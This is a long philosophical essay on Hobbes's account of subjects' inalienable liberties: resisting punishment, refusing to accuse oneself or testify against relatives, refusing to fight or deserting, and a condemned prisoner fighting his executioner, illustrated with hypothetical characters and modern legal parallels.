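This overstates the danger. Most people who owe a fine would be foolish to fight armed officers over it, whatever their rights. Hobbes gives them a peaceful alternative in chapter 21, where he lets subjects sue the sovereign over a bodily or financial penalty claimed under an existing law. He also discourages resistance in chapter 27 by treating a crime as worse if the criminal relied on strength or friends to resist the officers than if he hoped to run away. In his view, a man who runs is afraid, and his fear makes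 him more obedient afterwards.

Petrakis also wants to remove a contradiction. By authorizing the sovereign, criminals have made the sovereign's will to punish them their own, yet they also will to resist. Hobbes counts absurdity, including self-contradiction, as a kind of madness, but he treats the resisting prisoner as reasonable. On the narrowed reading, Clare would be reasoning badly both when she committed the fraud and when she ran. But there may be no contradiction if authorizing a punishment only permits it and doesn't promise submission. If there is a contradiction, narrowing the right doesn't remove it where the state still executes people.

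The proposal requires giving up what Hobbes plainly says in chapter 14, where he twice names imprisonment among the things people may always resist. It also makes a supposedly inalienable right depend on the sovereign's choice of penalties. A ruler could remove most prisoners' right to resist by abolishing execution and torture, and restore it by bringing them back. Someone would also have to decide whether years of solitary confinement count as extreme suffering.

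The broad reading, limited to the body, fits most of what Hobbes wrote, but it has a disadvantage for prisoners. Suppose the prison governor offers Clare a weekend at home if she promises to return on Sunday. She would benefit from promising, so Hobbes can't say here that submitting to prison brings no benefit. The governor would be trusting her much as a captor trusts a prisoner of war to pay his ransom, and Hobbes considers the prisoner of war's promise binding. But if no covenant can transfer the right to avoid imprisonment, Clare's promise does not bind her, and a cautious governor will keep her inside. On the narrowed reading she can bind herself to return, so the governor has better reason to let her go home.

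## Refusing to accuse oneself

Before a court could send Clare to prison, somebody had to prove the fraud, and the quickest way might have been to make her describe it. But in chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes declares a covenant to accuse oneself invalid without an assurance of pardon, so Clare may keep silent unless she has one.

Chapter 14 contains two arguments, one about the punishment that follows a confession and one about the worth of forced testimony. Hobbes uses the second mainly for people whom a court asks to testify against a father, a wife or a benefactor.

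### The punishment that follows a confession

Where there is no government, Hobbes says, everyone is their own judge, so there is no place for accusation. Under a government, punishment follows accusation. Punishment is force, and nobody is obliged to submit to force. He concludes that nobody can be obliged to accuse themselves.

The right to resist force does not by itself cover a suspect who keeps quiet under questioning, because nobody has used force on her yet. Hobbes needs a further premise, that people who cannot bind themselves to submit to arrest cannot bind themselves to accuse themselves either. This seems reasonable, since Clare gains no more by accusing herself than by submitting to arrest, and silence is a much milder act than fighting. It would be odd if she could fight the officers without injustice but could not stay silent without it.

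Alice Ristroph's *Sovereignty and Subversion* contrasts Hobbes's view of law, as a command to someone obliged to obey, with his view of punishment, as violence that its target may resist. An official's question to a suspect resembles both, because it is a command, but obeying it leads to punishment. Hobbes in effect treats the question as the start of the punishment.

It is then hard to say what would not count as the beginning of punishment. An order to hand over the account books could send Clare to prison as surely as an order to confess, and Hobbes's reasoning doesn't distinguish between the two. If it covers both, subjects may withhold almost anything that could convict them. The reasoning may also cover too little. Hobbes states the rule for crimes in general, but some crimes are punished only by a fine, which is not death, wounds or prison.

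*Is the Privilege a Good Idea?* collects modern defences of the right to silence, some of which resemble Hobbes's. One is that society hesitates to say anyone has a moral duty to bring conviction and imprisonment on themselves. Unlike Hobbes, these defenders also say that a government wrongs a person when it uses her as the means of her own destruction. Hobbes's right is only a liberty right, so the investigator has no duty to stop asking even though Clare has no duty to answer.

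### Testimony against a father, wife or benefactor

Hobbes extends the rule to accusing anyone "by whose Condemnation a man falls into misery". If such a witness testifies unwillingly, the court should presume that nature has corrupted the testimony and refuse to receive it. A witness whom the court should not believe is not bound to speak. A wife may still choose to accuse her husband, since the presumption applies only to testimony "not willingly given".

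The right to refuse to testify depends on the misery that testifying would cause the witness, rather than on kinship as such. The passage in *De Cive* about accusations that would leave the accuser a bitter life covers fathers and sons, husbands and wives, and anyone on whom the witness depends for a living. A clerk might therefore refuse to testify against the employer who feeds him, but might have no right to refuse to testify against a brother with whom he quarrelled years ago.

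As an argument about evidence, this is weaker than it looks, because bias seems to discredit only testimony that helps the accused. A wife's affection gives her a reason to say her husband is innocent. If she says under compulsion that he is guilty, she is speaking against her bias, and many judges would believe her all the more. The same is true of a confession, since few people falsely admit to something that will get them hanged.

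Hobbes could answer that compulsion introduces a second bias. The court has to threaten the unwilling wife, and she may then say whatever will end the threat. She may falsely deny her husband's guilt out of love or falsely accuse him out of fear, and the judge cannot tell which motive shaped her testimony. This is a better argument, but it depends on how severe the threat is. A small fine for refusing to testify would hardly make most people falsely accuse someone of murder.

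In chapter 21, Hobbes mentions only confessing one's own crime and does not repeat the rule about relatives. Perhaps refusing to testify against one's father belongs with the dangerous and dishonourable tasks that subjects may refuse when the purpose of government doesn't require them. One son's silence will rarely endanger the peace. On this reading, the son would have to speak if his father were plotting to blow up the city, whereas the argument in chapter 14 makes no exception for emergencies.

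### What a pardon changes

Suppose Clare kept the books for Daniel, who planned the fraud and took most of the money. The investigators want her to explain the scheme in court, and any honest explanation would convict her as well. Without a pardon, she may refuse. If the sovereign assures her of a pardon, her confession no longer leads to prison, so the argument from punishment doesn't apply. Her ordinary duty to obey returns, because a government that cannot get witnesses to speak will struggle to keep the peace.

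American courts treat a witness with immunity from prosecution in much the same way. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution says that nobody shall be compelled in a criminal case to be a witness against himself. *New Dimensions Against Self-Incrimination* quotes the Supreme Court's view in *Brown v. Walker* (1896) that the clause did not necessarily protect witnesses "against every possible detriment". In *Ullmann v. United States* (1956), the Court said that the clause protected people only from the danger of being forced to incriminate themselves. An immune witness must therefore speak even if she will lose her friends and her job by telling the truth. Hobbes would probably agree, since he does not think fear for one's reputation justifies breaking the law.

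He might disagree if Daniel had threatened to have Clare killed. A pardon protects her from punishment by the state but not from Daniel. Since subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign protects them, Clare could reasonably want a guard at her door as well as a pardon.

Clare's pardon also doesn't protect Daniel. If he is her father, or she depends on him for her living, his condemnation will still make her miserable, and she can still refuse to testify against him under the argument about corrupted testimony. Only a pardon for Daniel would change that, but he is the person the investigators most want to convict.

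It is also unclear what Hobbes's "assurance" can be. Suppose the sovereign pardons Clare, listens to her confession and then imprisons her anyway. Like David with Uriah, he has broken a law of nature but done her no injustice. She might plead the pardon before a judge, but only as long as the sovereign allows the suit. She may resist the officers, but she cannot take back what she said. Since no one can enforce a Hobbesian sovereign's promise, his assurance can only be a good reason to trust him, such as a record of honouring earlier pardons.

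### Torture

Hobbes says that courts should not count accusations made under torture as testimony. People under torture speak to ease their pain, not to inform the torturers. They act by the right of preserving their own lives, whether they save themselves by a true accusation or a false one.

But Hobbes doesn't forbid torture. He says its proper use is as a "means of conjecture, and light" in the further search for truth. He is more open about this in *De Cive*, where he says that no agreement obliges anyone to accuse himself, but that a public court may force him to answer by torture.

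If officers torture Daniel and he says that the money is under the warehouse floor, the court should not convict him on his word. But the officers may lift the floorboards, and money found there is evidence whether or not anyone believes Daniel. If he names an innocent neighbour instead, they should look for other evidence before they arrest her. Daniel does no injustice in Hobbes's sense by naming her, but the officers could still torture her too.

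This use of torture undermines Hobbes's argument about relatives. He says that people need not give testimony that a court should not believe. But if a tortured man's unreliable words are useful as clues, so are an unwilling wife's. She could tell the officers where to dig, and they could check without trusting her. Hobbes must therefore appeal to the witness's misery, and not just the unreliability of her testimony, to explain why she may keep silent.

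The eighteenth-century Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria rejected the torture of suspects altogether. In *Of torture* (2012), a chapter in Richard Bellamy's edition of his writings, he calls it a cruelty that most nations accept. Their reasons include forcing a confession, exploiting contradictions in a suspect's answers and uncovering accomplices. The last two are close to Hobbes's "conjecture". Beccaria objects that nobody may call a man guilty before the judge reaches a verdict.

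Hobbes accepts a similar principle in chapter 28 of *Leviathan*. He says that restraint before a hearing is for safe custody, and that any hurt it causes beyond what custody requires is against the law of nature. It is hard to see how torture could meet that standard. By Hobbes's own principles, then, a sovereign who tortures suspects seems to sin against God, though he does them no injustice. Hobbes does not draw this conclusion, and in chapter 14 he writes about torture as if it were an ordinary way to question suspects.

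American judges have disagreed about whether torture itself violates the Fifth Amendment or only the use of its results in court. FindLaw's *Dershowitz Asks Is There A Right To Remain Silent?*, a review of a book by the lawyer Alan Dershowitz, describes a case in which three justices thought officials could violate the privilege against self-incrimination by torture or its close equivalent, even if no criminal court ever heard the answers. Hobbes's rule about torture, by contrast, concerns how courts should weigh what the victim said.

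### The oath and the defence lawyers

In Hobbes's England, the main dispute over forced answers was about the ex officio oath. The High Commission, a church court, and the Star Chamber, a royal one, used it to make suspects swear to answer truthfully without first telling them the charges. A guilty suspect who took the oath had to accuse himself or commit perjury, and refusing it was contempt of court. In 1637 the Star Chamber had John Lilburne arrested for importing condemned pamphlets from Holland. *The Enduring Lesson of John Lilburne's Saga* describes how Lilburne, who was 23, called the oath "against the law of God" and refused to swear until he knew the charges.

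In chapter 14, Hobbes says that an oath adds nothing to an obligation, so an unlawful covenant does not bind even if sworn. If a covenant to accuse oneself is void, then swearing to it does not make it binding, and Lilburne could have taken the oath and then kept silent about his crimes. This would not have helped him, because he thought the oath itself offended God. Hobbes would also not have agreed that a subject has a right against the sovereign to demand to know the charges.

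Historians long credited the reaction against these courts with creating the modern privilege against self-incrimination. Levy says in *Lilburne, John (1614–1657)* that the privilege became an established rule of the common law primarily because of Lilburne. Langbein (1994) rejects this account in *The Historical Origins of the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination at Common Law*. He argues that criminal procedure prevented such a privilege from developing until the end of the eighteenth century, and that defence counsel, not the English revolutions, then created it.

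His explanation makes sense of how trials worked. A defendant without a lawyer has to answer the accusations himself, so if he stays silent he has no defence. Once a lawyer can question the witnesses and challenge the evidence, the defendant can stay silent and still have a defence. An essay from the Heritage Foundation also stresses defence counsel, but traces the earliest clear statement of the privilege in England to the customary law of Europe. So the idea could have been familiar long before English defendants were able to make much use of it.

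Part of the disagreement may be about which right people mean. McInerney (2014), in *The Privilege against Self-Incrimination from Early Origins to Judges' Rules*, separates the witness's privilege, the defendant's right not to give evidence at trial, and the suspect's right to silence before trial. He argues that each has its own history and that historians have confused them. Hobbes has one rule for anyone whom the sovereign or his officials question about a crime of their own, at any stage. If Langbein is right about the dates, Hobbes was working out what subjects could have given up, rather than reporting a settled rule of English courts.

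### Whether silence implies a right to rebel

*The Privilege's Last Stand* (Michael S. Green, 1999) gives the modern privilege a more rebellious meaning. Green, a law professor, is not the Michael Green who wrote the Pomona notes. He starts from the later English philosopher John Locke rather than from Hobbes. Locke held that people who form a government give up their natural right to judge and punish offences for themselves. Green explains in *Locke and Anarchic Constitutional Rights* that it is then puzzling for them to keep a right to obstruct the government's judgment by withholding what they know.

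Green rejected the usual justifications for the privilege against self-incrimination and proposed that it symbolizes each person's right to decide whether the government is acting within its authority. In *The Paradox of Auxiliary Rights* (2002), he developed the difficulty behind this idea. Suppose a woman resists a law because she thinks it violates a right she never gave up, and the government disagrees. If the government cannot settle the matter, each individual sets the limits of its authority, which is anarchy; if it can, the government sets its own limits. Green argues that the privilege protects people like her, and that this is why its critics call it anarchic and its supporters call it a defence against tyranny.

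The pardon condition is a good test of this proposal. Immunity ends the American privilege, just as pardon ends Hobbes's liberty to withhold a confession. The danger to the person who speaks explains this more easily than a right to rebel does. If the privilege stood for a right to judge the government, immunity should not end it, because a dissenter who thinks a law illegitimate has as much reason to refuse to help enforce it after a promise of immunity as before, especially if the prosecutor wants the names of her friends.

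Green could reply that limits of this kind are arbitrary compromises, since he thinks courts cannot draw a satisfying line around the privilege. But then almost any rule would fit his theory. The historical evidence for his view is also mixed. Lilburne was certainly defying the authority of his judges, but if Langbein is right, the common-law privilege came more from lawyers trying to get their clients acquitted. Green no longer thinks the paradox attracts people to the privilege. He now attributes their attachment to widespread ambivalence about government and a wish to keep some of the independence of life without it, though he still thinks the privilege conflicts with the authority of the state.

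Hobbes's version of the right to refuse self-accusation conflicts less with the sovereign's authority. A thief who refuses to confess only has to think that confessing will hurt him. He can still accept that the law against theft is valid and that the court has a right to try him. He must judge for himself whether to trust an assurance of pardon, but this judgment about danger does not let him decide the limits of the sovereign's power.

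Gutnick Allen, who finds no right to rebel in Hobbes, describes the true liberties as "instances of inalienable self-representation". This suits confession well. The sovereign acts in Clare's name when he makes the law against fraud and when he condemns her under it, but he can't confess in her name, because only she can do that. The description fits a wife's refusal to testify less well, because the punishment threatens someone else.

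### Punishing silence

Clare has no duty to confess, but the sovereign can still punish her for refusing. In Part II of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that the liberty of subjects does not limit the sovereign's power of life and death. He gives the example of Jephthah, a biblical leader who had his daughter sacrificed to keep a vow, and says that in such cases a sovereign may put people to death, without wronging them, for something they were at liberty to do. By the same reasoning, a sovereign could imprison Clare for her silence without doing her an injustice.

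It is less clear that Hobbes could call this punishment. In chapter 28 he defines punishment as an evil that public authority inflicts for breaking the law, and he says that punishing innocent subjects is against the law of nature. If no law could oblige Clare to confess, her silence was no more a crime than the starving man's theft, and a sovereign who hurts her for it alone seems to be hurting someone innocent of what he is punishing. The sovereign would answer to God for that. But Hobbes also speaks of punishing the soldier who refuses to fight, though the soldier too may have done no injustice, so he doesn't always keep to his own definition.

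Hobbes's remarks on torture supply a practical objection to punishing silence. If the penalty for silence is heavier than the penalty for fraud, Clare will do better to confess whether she is guilty or not. Her confession then spares her the heavier penalty but is very weak evidence of guilt. If the penalty for silence is lighter, a guilty person will often prefer to accept it. So a threat strong enough to make everyone talk is likely to make what they say unreliable.

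The sovereign could instead leave silence unpunished and allow judges to treat it as a sign of guilt. *The Minimalist Privilege* argues that the Fifth Amendment originally prevented forced incrimination under oath or torture but still let American courts count silence against the accused. Today the rule is stricter. Taylor, in *Rethinking the Fifth Amendment (Again)*, found Timothy McVeigh's failure to deny the Oklahoma City bombing charge the most convincing evidence of his guilt. McVeigh was then awaiting trial, and if he refused to testify, the prosecutor could not comment on the refusal and the judge would tell the jury to infer nothing from it.

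Nothing in Hobbes requires the stricter rule. Elsewhere in chapter 14 he includes silence among the signs from which people infer what someone intends, and a judge who draws a conclusion from Clare's silence is not obliging her to speak. Her liberty does little for her if the judge, or a machine, can reliably work out what she withholds. But how much her silence proves depends on whether innocent suspects would also stay silent. If they would, because they distrust the court or fear that an honest answer will place them near the crime, a judge who treats silence as guilt will convict some of them.

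Letting the guilty keep silent may even help innocent people who choose to speak. A guilty suspect who has to say something will probably lie, and a jury that hears many convincing lies will be slower to believe an honest denial. Green rejected this defence of the privilege in 1999, but *Locke and Anarchic Constitutional Rights* notes that Daniel Seidmann and Alex Stein took it up a year later using game theory. The defence works only if guilty suspects prefer silence to lying, and they have less reason to do so when the court counts silence against them.

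## Refusing to fight and running from battle

In chapter 21, Hobbes says that subjects may refuse dangerous orders unless refusing would frustrate the purpose of government, and then that "upon this ground" a man may often refuse to fight without injustice. He could have relied instead on the right that no covenant can transfer, as he does for a suspect who refuses to confess, since a battle threatens a man's life more directly than an investigator's question does.

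Hobbes's limits on the liberty to refuse to fight also show that it isn't a reserved right, because a man can lose it by enlisting and nobody has it when the commonwealth needs everyone to fight. A prisoner, by contrast, keeps the right to resist his executioner whatever he has agreed to and however much the state needs his death.

Suppose the sovereign orders a county to send a thousand men to a war overseas. His officers choose Peter, a rich clothier, and Hugh, a weaver, who would rather stay at home. Hobbes gives the sovereign the right to make war, to decide how large an army he needs and to tax his subjects to pay for it, so neither man can complain that the order is unlawful. Even if they do no injustice by refusing, the sovereign still has the right to hang them for it.

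### Peter sends a substitute

Peter pays Jack, a labourer, to fight in his place. Hobbes says that a man who sends a "sufficient" soldier does not desert the service of the commonwealth. Susanne Sreedhar explains the reasoning in *In Harm's Way*, a chapter of Lloyd's *Hobbes Today* (2013). The sovereign wanted a thousand soldiers and still gets a thousand, so the sovereign loses nothing by Peter's refusal, whether Peter refused because he was afraid or because he was busy.

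The sovereign may even gain from the exchange, because Peter, as a conscript, could have run from the battle in terror without injustice, whereas Jack may not, since he has enlisted.

Everyone has the liberty to send a substitute, but only people with money can use it. Sreedhar finds this troubling because the safety of the rich then depends on others being poor enough to take the risk for a wage. The liberty also shrinks as the war grows, because the sovereign conscripts more men and leaves fewer for hire. When he needs everybody, no substitutes are left.

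Hobbes's answer is less clear if Peter is not afraid and sends nobody, but wants to stay for the wool sales. Johann Sommerville and Deborah Baumgold think that subjects normally have a duty to fight when the sovereign orders it, and that Hobbes is listing exceptions. Sreedhar thinks that subjects are normally exempt and that enlistment and emergencies are the exceptions. She cites Hobbes's marginal note that subjects are not bound to warfare "unless they voluntarily undertake it". She also cites chapter 28, where he says that men whom the sovereign orders to leave their own business and serve the public without pay have no duty to do so unless the service cannot otherwise be done.

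The marginal note is good evidence for her view. The passage in chapter 28 is weaker evidence, because it concerns unpaid service and a sovereign could pay his conscripts. Hobbes also calls fear an "excuse", and people need an excuse only for failing to do what they ought to have done.

Hobbes's own test may make it unnecessary to choose. Peter's absence alone will never lose a war, so applying the test to one refusal at a time would excuse every conscript. It makes more sense to ask what would happen if everyone in Peter's position stayed at home. If the sovereign has enough volunteers to do without them all, Peter may go to the wool sales. If he has few volunteers, Peter must fight or find a substitute.

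### Hugh runs away

Hugh can't afford a substitute, and he is terrified. Hobbes allows for "natural timorousness" in women, who he says aren't expected to do such dangerous service, and in "men of feminine courage". If Hugh avoids the battle, he is a coward but not unjust. If he goes and then runs from fear when the firing starts, he acts dishonourably but still not unjustly. He would act unjustly if he ran because the enemy had paid him to.

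It is harder to see how the liberty to run from battle follows from the purpose of government, since an army whose soldiers run away cannot defend anyone. Sreedhar considers two explanations. One is that a sensible sovereign knows that some men will run and raises a larger army to make up for it. In the Latin edition of 1668, Hobbes says that something must be subtracted from the sovereign's right because some men are naturally timid. On this explanation, Hugh's flight doesn't frustrate the purpose of government because the sovereign has already allowed for it.

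Sreedhar prefers the other explanation, that subjects keep a general right to preserve themselves. Hugh on the battlefield is like the starving man who steals bread, because each thinks he will die now unless he breaks the rule. This accounts for the sympathy in Hobbes's tone. But it turns the excuse of fear into a reserved right, so Hobbes has to explain how a recruit can lose that right by taking money.

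The first explanation fits the text better, although it makes Hugh's liberty depend on how many others are as frightened as he is. An army can spare a few frightened men. But if half the county refused to fight, the sovereign might be unable to defend anyone, and by Hobbes's test these men would have to fight despite their fear.

Hobbes still lets other people despise Hugh. Parsons (2020), in *Contract, Gender, and the Emergence of the Civil-Military Distinction*, argues that Hobbes and other contract theorists could not justify military service by contract alone. He thinks they assumed that men, as men, should be willing to sacrifice themselves for their families and communities. The phrase "feminine courage" supports this reading. The word "dishonourably" does too, since a man who is ashamed to run may stay in line even when he has no duty to. But Hobbes asks less of men than this reading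 suggests, because he does not call them unjust for failing to live up to the ideal.

### Jack takes the money

Jack has enlisted, so Hobbes says he must go to battle and must not run from it without his captain's leave. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer thought Hobbes was not entitled to this conclusion. In his essay *The Obligation to Die for the State* (1970), which Sreedhar quotes, Walzer accepts that a soldier can sell his labour but says he cannot sell his right of self-defence, which must sometimes include running away. He concludes that "for Hobbes there can be no obligation to die of any sort".

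Baumgold, who wrote about Hobbes on military service in *Subjects and Soldiers* (1983) and a 1988 book, gives the usual reply. She distinguishes the covenant that creates the government from the "soldier contract" that a recruit makes when he enlists. Pomona College's *Liberty of Subjects* makes the same distinction, saying that the social contract obliges nobody to serve but that Hobbes treats differently those who specifically agree to risk their lives. So Jack owes more than Hugh because he has promised more.

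This explains where Jack's duty comes from, but Walzer's point was that nobody can make such a promise. According to Sreedhar, Baumgold assumes that soldiers give up the right of self-defence when they contract to serve. Sreedhar tries to show how they could. In her view, people can't give up this right when they set up a government, because they set it up to be safe. A recruit presumably doesn't enlist to improve his chances of survival, so giving up the right doesn't defeat his purpose. It also serves the sovereign's purpose, since he couldn't keep an effective army if soldiers could leave whenever they judged it too dangerous to stay.

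On Sreedhar's account, Jack may still defend himself against the enemy, but he must obey his captain even if he expects to die. She borrows Locke's example of a sergeant who orders a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon. She also applies the account to eighteen US Army reservists who faced charges in 2004 for refusing to drive a fuel convoy, in unarmoured trucks and without an armed escort, along a dangerous 207-mile route in Iraq. She thinks Hobbes would call their refusal unjust if they had enlisted voluntarily, but would probably excuse them if the army had kept them on against their will after their terms ended, because they would then be more like conscripts.

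Sreedhar's account is hard to reconcile with chapter 14, where Hobbes says that avoiding death, wounds and imprisonment is the only purpose of laying down "any" right. He doesn't limit this to the covenant that creates a government. Jack's case is also a problem for her account. He took the money because he was hungry, and Sreedhar expects many recruits to be poor people driven by need. If Jack enlisted to stay alive, by her own principle he can't have given up the right to preserve himself.

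It may be better to say that Jack promised to take a risk. Baron (2010), in *Dying for the state*, notes that Walzer distinguished risking one's life from losing it, though the distinction did not affect his argument. It matters a good deal for Hobbes. If Jack would probably have starved that winter, and nine soldiers in ten come home, he is safer for having enlisted. He has given up running as a way to save himself, but he keeps his weapon and his comrades, and he may fight anyone who attacks him. His promise is therefore very different from a promise not to resist a killer.

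This also explains why enlisting removes the excuse of fear. Hugh never said that he was brave, but when Jack enrolled, he gave the sovereign a reason to expect him to stand and fight. His captain relied on this when he placed Jack in the line.

On this reading, Jack might still refuse to march up to the cannon, since an order to accept almost certain death is close to an order to kill himself. Walzer would then be right that Hobbes leaves no obligation to die, but wrong if he inferred that there is no obligation to fight. Sreedhar could object that Hobbes makes no exception for hopeless orders in chapter 21. But *A Review, and Conclusion*, at the end of *Leviathan*, suggests that soldiers do not give up their safety altogether. Hobbes says there that a soldier may not submit to the enemy while his own side "keeps the field" and supplies him, because he can't yet complain that he lacks protection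 or the means to live as a soldier. When that support fails, he may seek protection wherever he most hopes to find it. If Jack had given up his preservation completely, it would be odd for his duty to end when his army could no longer feed him.

### The enemy invades

Suppose a foreign army lands on the coast, and the country's defence needs everyone who can bear arms. Peter can't hire a substitute, because every possible substitute must fight too. Hugh can't refuse to fight on the grounds that he is afraid. If they could, Hobbes says, they would have set up the commonwealth in vain.

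But Hugh is as frightened as before, and he hasn't contracted to serve as a soldier. Sreedhar takes David Gauthier, another interpreter of Hobbes, to think that ordinary subjects accept a soldier's obligations in such an emergency as part of the original covenant. She thinks they owe only as much help as they can give. The Latin edition assigns the duty to everyone who can bear arms "or contribute something, however little, to victory". If Hugh can't face the enemy, he might dig trenches or carry powder. Hobbes is stricter in the English version, where he blames people who lack "the purpose or courage" to preserve the commonwealth. But the Latin wording is his later revision, so it is probably the better guide to his settled view.

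In *A Review, and Conclusion*, Hobbes also adds a law of nature to those in chapter 15. It binds every man, "as much as in him lieth", to protect in war the authority that protects him in peace. He argues that someone who claims a natural right to preserve his own body contradicts himself if he also claims a right to destroy the person whose strength preserves it. He thinks the law follows from the ones he already gave, but that the times require him to repeat it.

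Hobbes's argument proves less than the law requires. It shows that Hugh may not join the invaders, because he would be helping to destroy his protector, but it doesn't show that he may not hide in his cellar. To establish a duty to help, Hobbes needs the argument from chapter 21 that if everyone hides, nobody will have a protector for long.

The law's wording doesn't require subjects to fight in every war, which would abolish the liberty to refuse. Subjects can protect the sovereign by paying taxes, housing soldiers or sending a substitute, and a campaign to conquer territory overseas may not protect him at all. The liberty in chapter 21 is only to refuse "without injustice", and injustice for Hobbes is the breach of a covenant, so a man could break this law of nature by refusing and still not act unjustly. The law therefore narrows the liberty very little in the overseas war. In the invasion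 it mostly repeats what chapter 21 already requires, though it gives Hugh a further reason to help.

Hobbes also keeps the distinction between subjects and soldiers during the invasion. If the enemy takes Hugh's town and controls his means of living, he may submit at once, even while the sovereign's army is still fighting elsewhere, but Jack, who is a soldier, may not. This counts against the view attributed to Gauthier, because if the emergency had given Hugh a soldier's obligations, he would have to hold out as long as Jack.

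The emergency rule applies only when defence needs everyone at once, so a sovereign can't easily invoke it for every war. Baron observes that a duty to fight when the commonwealth is under threat would seem to exclude wars of aggression, but that Hobbes lets the sovereign go to war whenever he thinks the commonwealth's security and prosperity require it. Subjects can't overrule his decision to fight overseas. But if he asks one county for a thousand men, he shows that he doesn't need everyone. To invoke the rule believably, he would have to call up everyone, including farmers and weavers, which few rulers would do for a distant conquest.

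### Whether such a state could field an army

Walzer and Gregory Kavka thought that a commonwealth of the people Hobbes describes would probably not last long, because its members would be unable or unwilling to defend it. Richard Flathman, another critic whom Sreedhar quotes, called Hobbes's state a "paper tiger". Baron points out that real states, democracies and dictatorships alike, have been extremely successful at sending their citizens to war. But the critics could answer that real people are more willing to die for a cause than Hobbes's subjects are.

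The sovereign can use the threat of punishment to keep frightened men in battle, even if they have no duty to stay. Suppose one soldier in ten dies in a battle, and the officers catch and hang half of all deserters. Hugh is then safer staying than running, so his fear will keep him there. But someone has to catch the deserters, and if the enforcers are as frightened as Hugh, they will run too. Edwin Curley, who edited *Leviathan*, doubted that Hobbes could explain where such enforcers would come from.

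So the sovereign needs a core of soldiers like Jack, who have promised to stay and can mostly face danger. On Hobbes's account, he can pay for this standing force with taxes, which Peter has no liberty to refuse. The Latin version of chapter 28 adds that even the lowest soldier can demand his wages as owed to him by right.

Hobbes also recognises that some people are brave. In *Behemoth*, his history of the civil war, he says that soldiers may need fortitude, but that for other private men "the less they dare, the better". Sreedhar suggests that the army gives an outlet to people who value honour or gain above their lives and who would cause trouble at home. But once the sovereign has armed such men, they may not fear his punishments either. In *A Review, and Conclusion*, Hobbes says that courage inclines people to private revenge and sometimes to disturbing the peace, while timidity inclines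 them to desert the public defence. He thinks that education and discipline can teach people to fear the laws without fearing the enemy, and cites his friend Sidney Godolphin, who died early in the civil war, as an example.

One admirable friend doesn't show that a state can train thousands of people this way. Still, a state should be able to defend itself with paid volunteers, some conscripts who fear the gallows more than the enemy, and a general duty to help in an invasion. A long war abroad would be much harder to sustain. As the volunteers died, substitutes would become expensive and more conscripts would be men like Hugh, yet the sovereign could not honestly claim that he needed everyone. Unless he could replace his soldiers with machines, he would have to raise their pay or make peace. Sreedhar thinks a wise Hobbesian sovereign would fight only when he had to, and would teach his subjects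 patriotic or religious reasons to defend him.

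## The condemned prisoner who fights the executioner

Suppose that Jack, the labourer who enlisted in Peter's place, runs from battle without his captain's leave, and a court sentences him to hang for desertion. On the scaffold he knocks the executioner down and tries to escape. Hobbes holds that Jack acted unjustly by deserting but not by fighting the executioner, and that the sovereign does him no injustice by hanging him.

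The Earl of Clarendon, a royalist statesman whose book against *Leviathan* came out in 1676, after his death, thought it made no sense to say that a prisoner may resist an execution the sovereign has a right to carry out. *The Rights To Punish and Resist Punishment in Hobbes's Leviathan* (Schrock 1991) quotes his objection that "no man can legally take his life from him who may lawfully defend it". If Clarendon is right, Hobbes must either give up the prisoner's right to resist or admit that the sovereign has no right to execute anybody.

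According to Schrock, Hobbes was the first political thinker to say that a guilty subject may resist a sovereign who is punishing him lawfully. Schrock complains that modern readers have taken this too calmly. Howard Warrender, a leading interpreter of the 1950s, wrote that both sides might be completely justified and that such situations are typical of Hobbes. Schrock thinks Hobbes's picture of armed guards leading criminals to execution makes the right to resist look tamer than it is. The prisoner keeps part of the right of nature, which Hobbes sums up in chapter 14 as defending ourselves "by all means we can".

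### Where the right to punish comes from

In chapter 28 of *Leviathan*, right after defining punishment, Hobbes asks "by what door" the right to punish came in. It can't have come from a promise to submit, because nobody can covenant not to resist violence. A person who becomes a subject gives up the right to defend others and takes on a duty to help the sovereign punish them, but he doesn't give up the right to defend himself or agree to help punish himself. Hobbes concludes that the right to punish does not rest on "any concession, or gift of the Subjects".

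Hobbes answers that the sovereign already had the right to punish. Before there was a government, everyone could do whatever they thought necessary to stay alive, including "subduing, hurting, or killing" anyone else. The subjects laid this right down but the sovereign kept his, so it was "not given, but left to him, and to him only". They did strengthen him to use it, because they no longer compete with him in using violence and must help him when he uses it on others.

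This explains why only the sovereign may punish, but the right of nature is a right to save one's own life, and Pomona College's *Hobbes on punishment* points out that most crimes do not threaten the sovereign's life. A man who steals his neighbour's cow does not endanger the king. This problem is not too serious, since people judge for themselves what their safety requires. Ristroph (2009), in *Respect and Resistance in Punishment Theory*, observes that a ruler might think his long-term security depends on using force against lawbreakers in general.

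Ristroph also raises a harder problem. The right of nature belongs to people who can die, but the sovereign is an office that the subjects create by their covenant, so it had no rights before then. Where one man rules, Hobbes could say that the man kept his natural right when he took office. This is harder to say of an assembly, and it doesn't work well for a king who inherits. A king's son is presumably his father's subject until the old king dies. If he laid down his right to everything as the other subjects did, he no longer has it and needs some other source for his right to hang Jack.

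A right to punish people requires more than a natural right to hurt them. In chapter 28, Hobbes distinguishes punishment from hostility, his term for force against an enemy. Harm inflicted without a public hearing is hostility, and so is harm for something that was legal at the time. If the sovereign exceeds the penalty set by law, the excess is hostility too. Without a government there are no laws or courts, so nobody can punish anyone. The natural right that everyone had before government therefore can't by itself explain what makes Jack's hanging a punishment.

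### The author of his own hanging

Elsewhere Hobbes says that subjects do authorize their own punishment. In chapter 18 he says that if the sovereign kills or punishes a man for trying to depose him, the man is "author of his own punishment", because the covenant makes him the author of everything the sovereign does. Hobbes also counts the right to punish among those that follow from the subjects' authorization.

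Hobbes returns to the idea in chapter 28, four paragraphs after denying that the subjects gave the sovereign the right to punish. He says a usurper can't punish anyone, because a usurper's acts "have not for Author, the person condemned". This implies that when a lawful sovereign hangs Jack, Jack is one of the authors of the hanging.

Many readers think Hobbes contradicts himself. Peter Steinberger, whom Sheridan quotes, thinks the contradiction raises "serious doubts" about Hobbes's political thought in general. But the passages conflict only if authorizing an act requires giving someone the right to do it, and Hobbes's critics have often assumed this without argument.

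### Two liberties

Clarendon assumed instead that if the sovereign has a right to hang Jack, then Jack has a duty to let him. This overlooks the distinction between claim rights and liberty rights, which the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld (1879–1918) worked out. Hohfeld treated every right as a relation between two people, so if one person has a liberty, which he called a privilege, the other has no claim against its exercise.

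In these terms, Jack's right to resist means that he has no duty to the sovereign to submit, and the sovereign's right to hang Jack means that the sovereign has no duty to Jack to spare him. Both rights can exist together because neither is a claim right. If one were, the other party would have a duty not to do what he is supposedly free to do.

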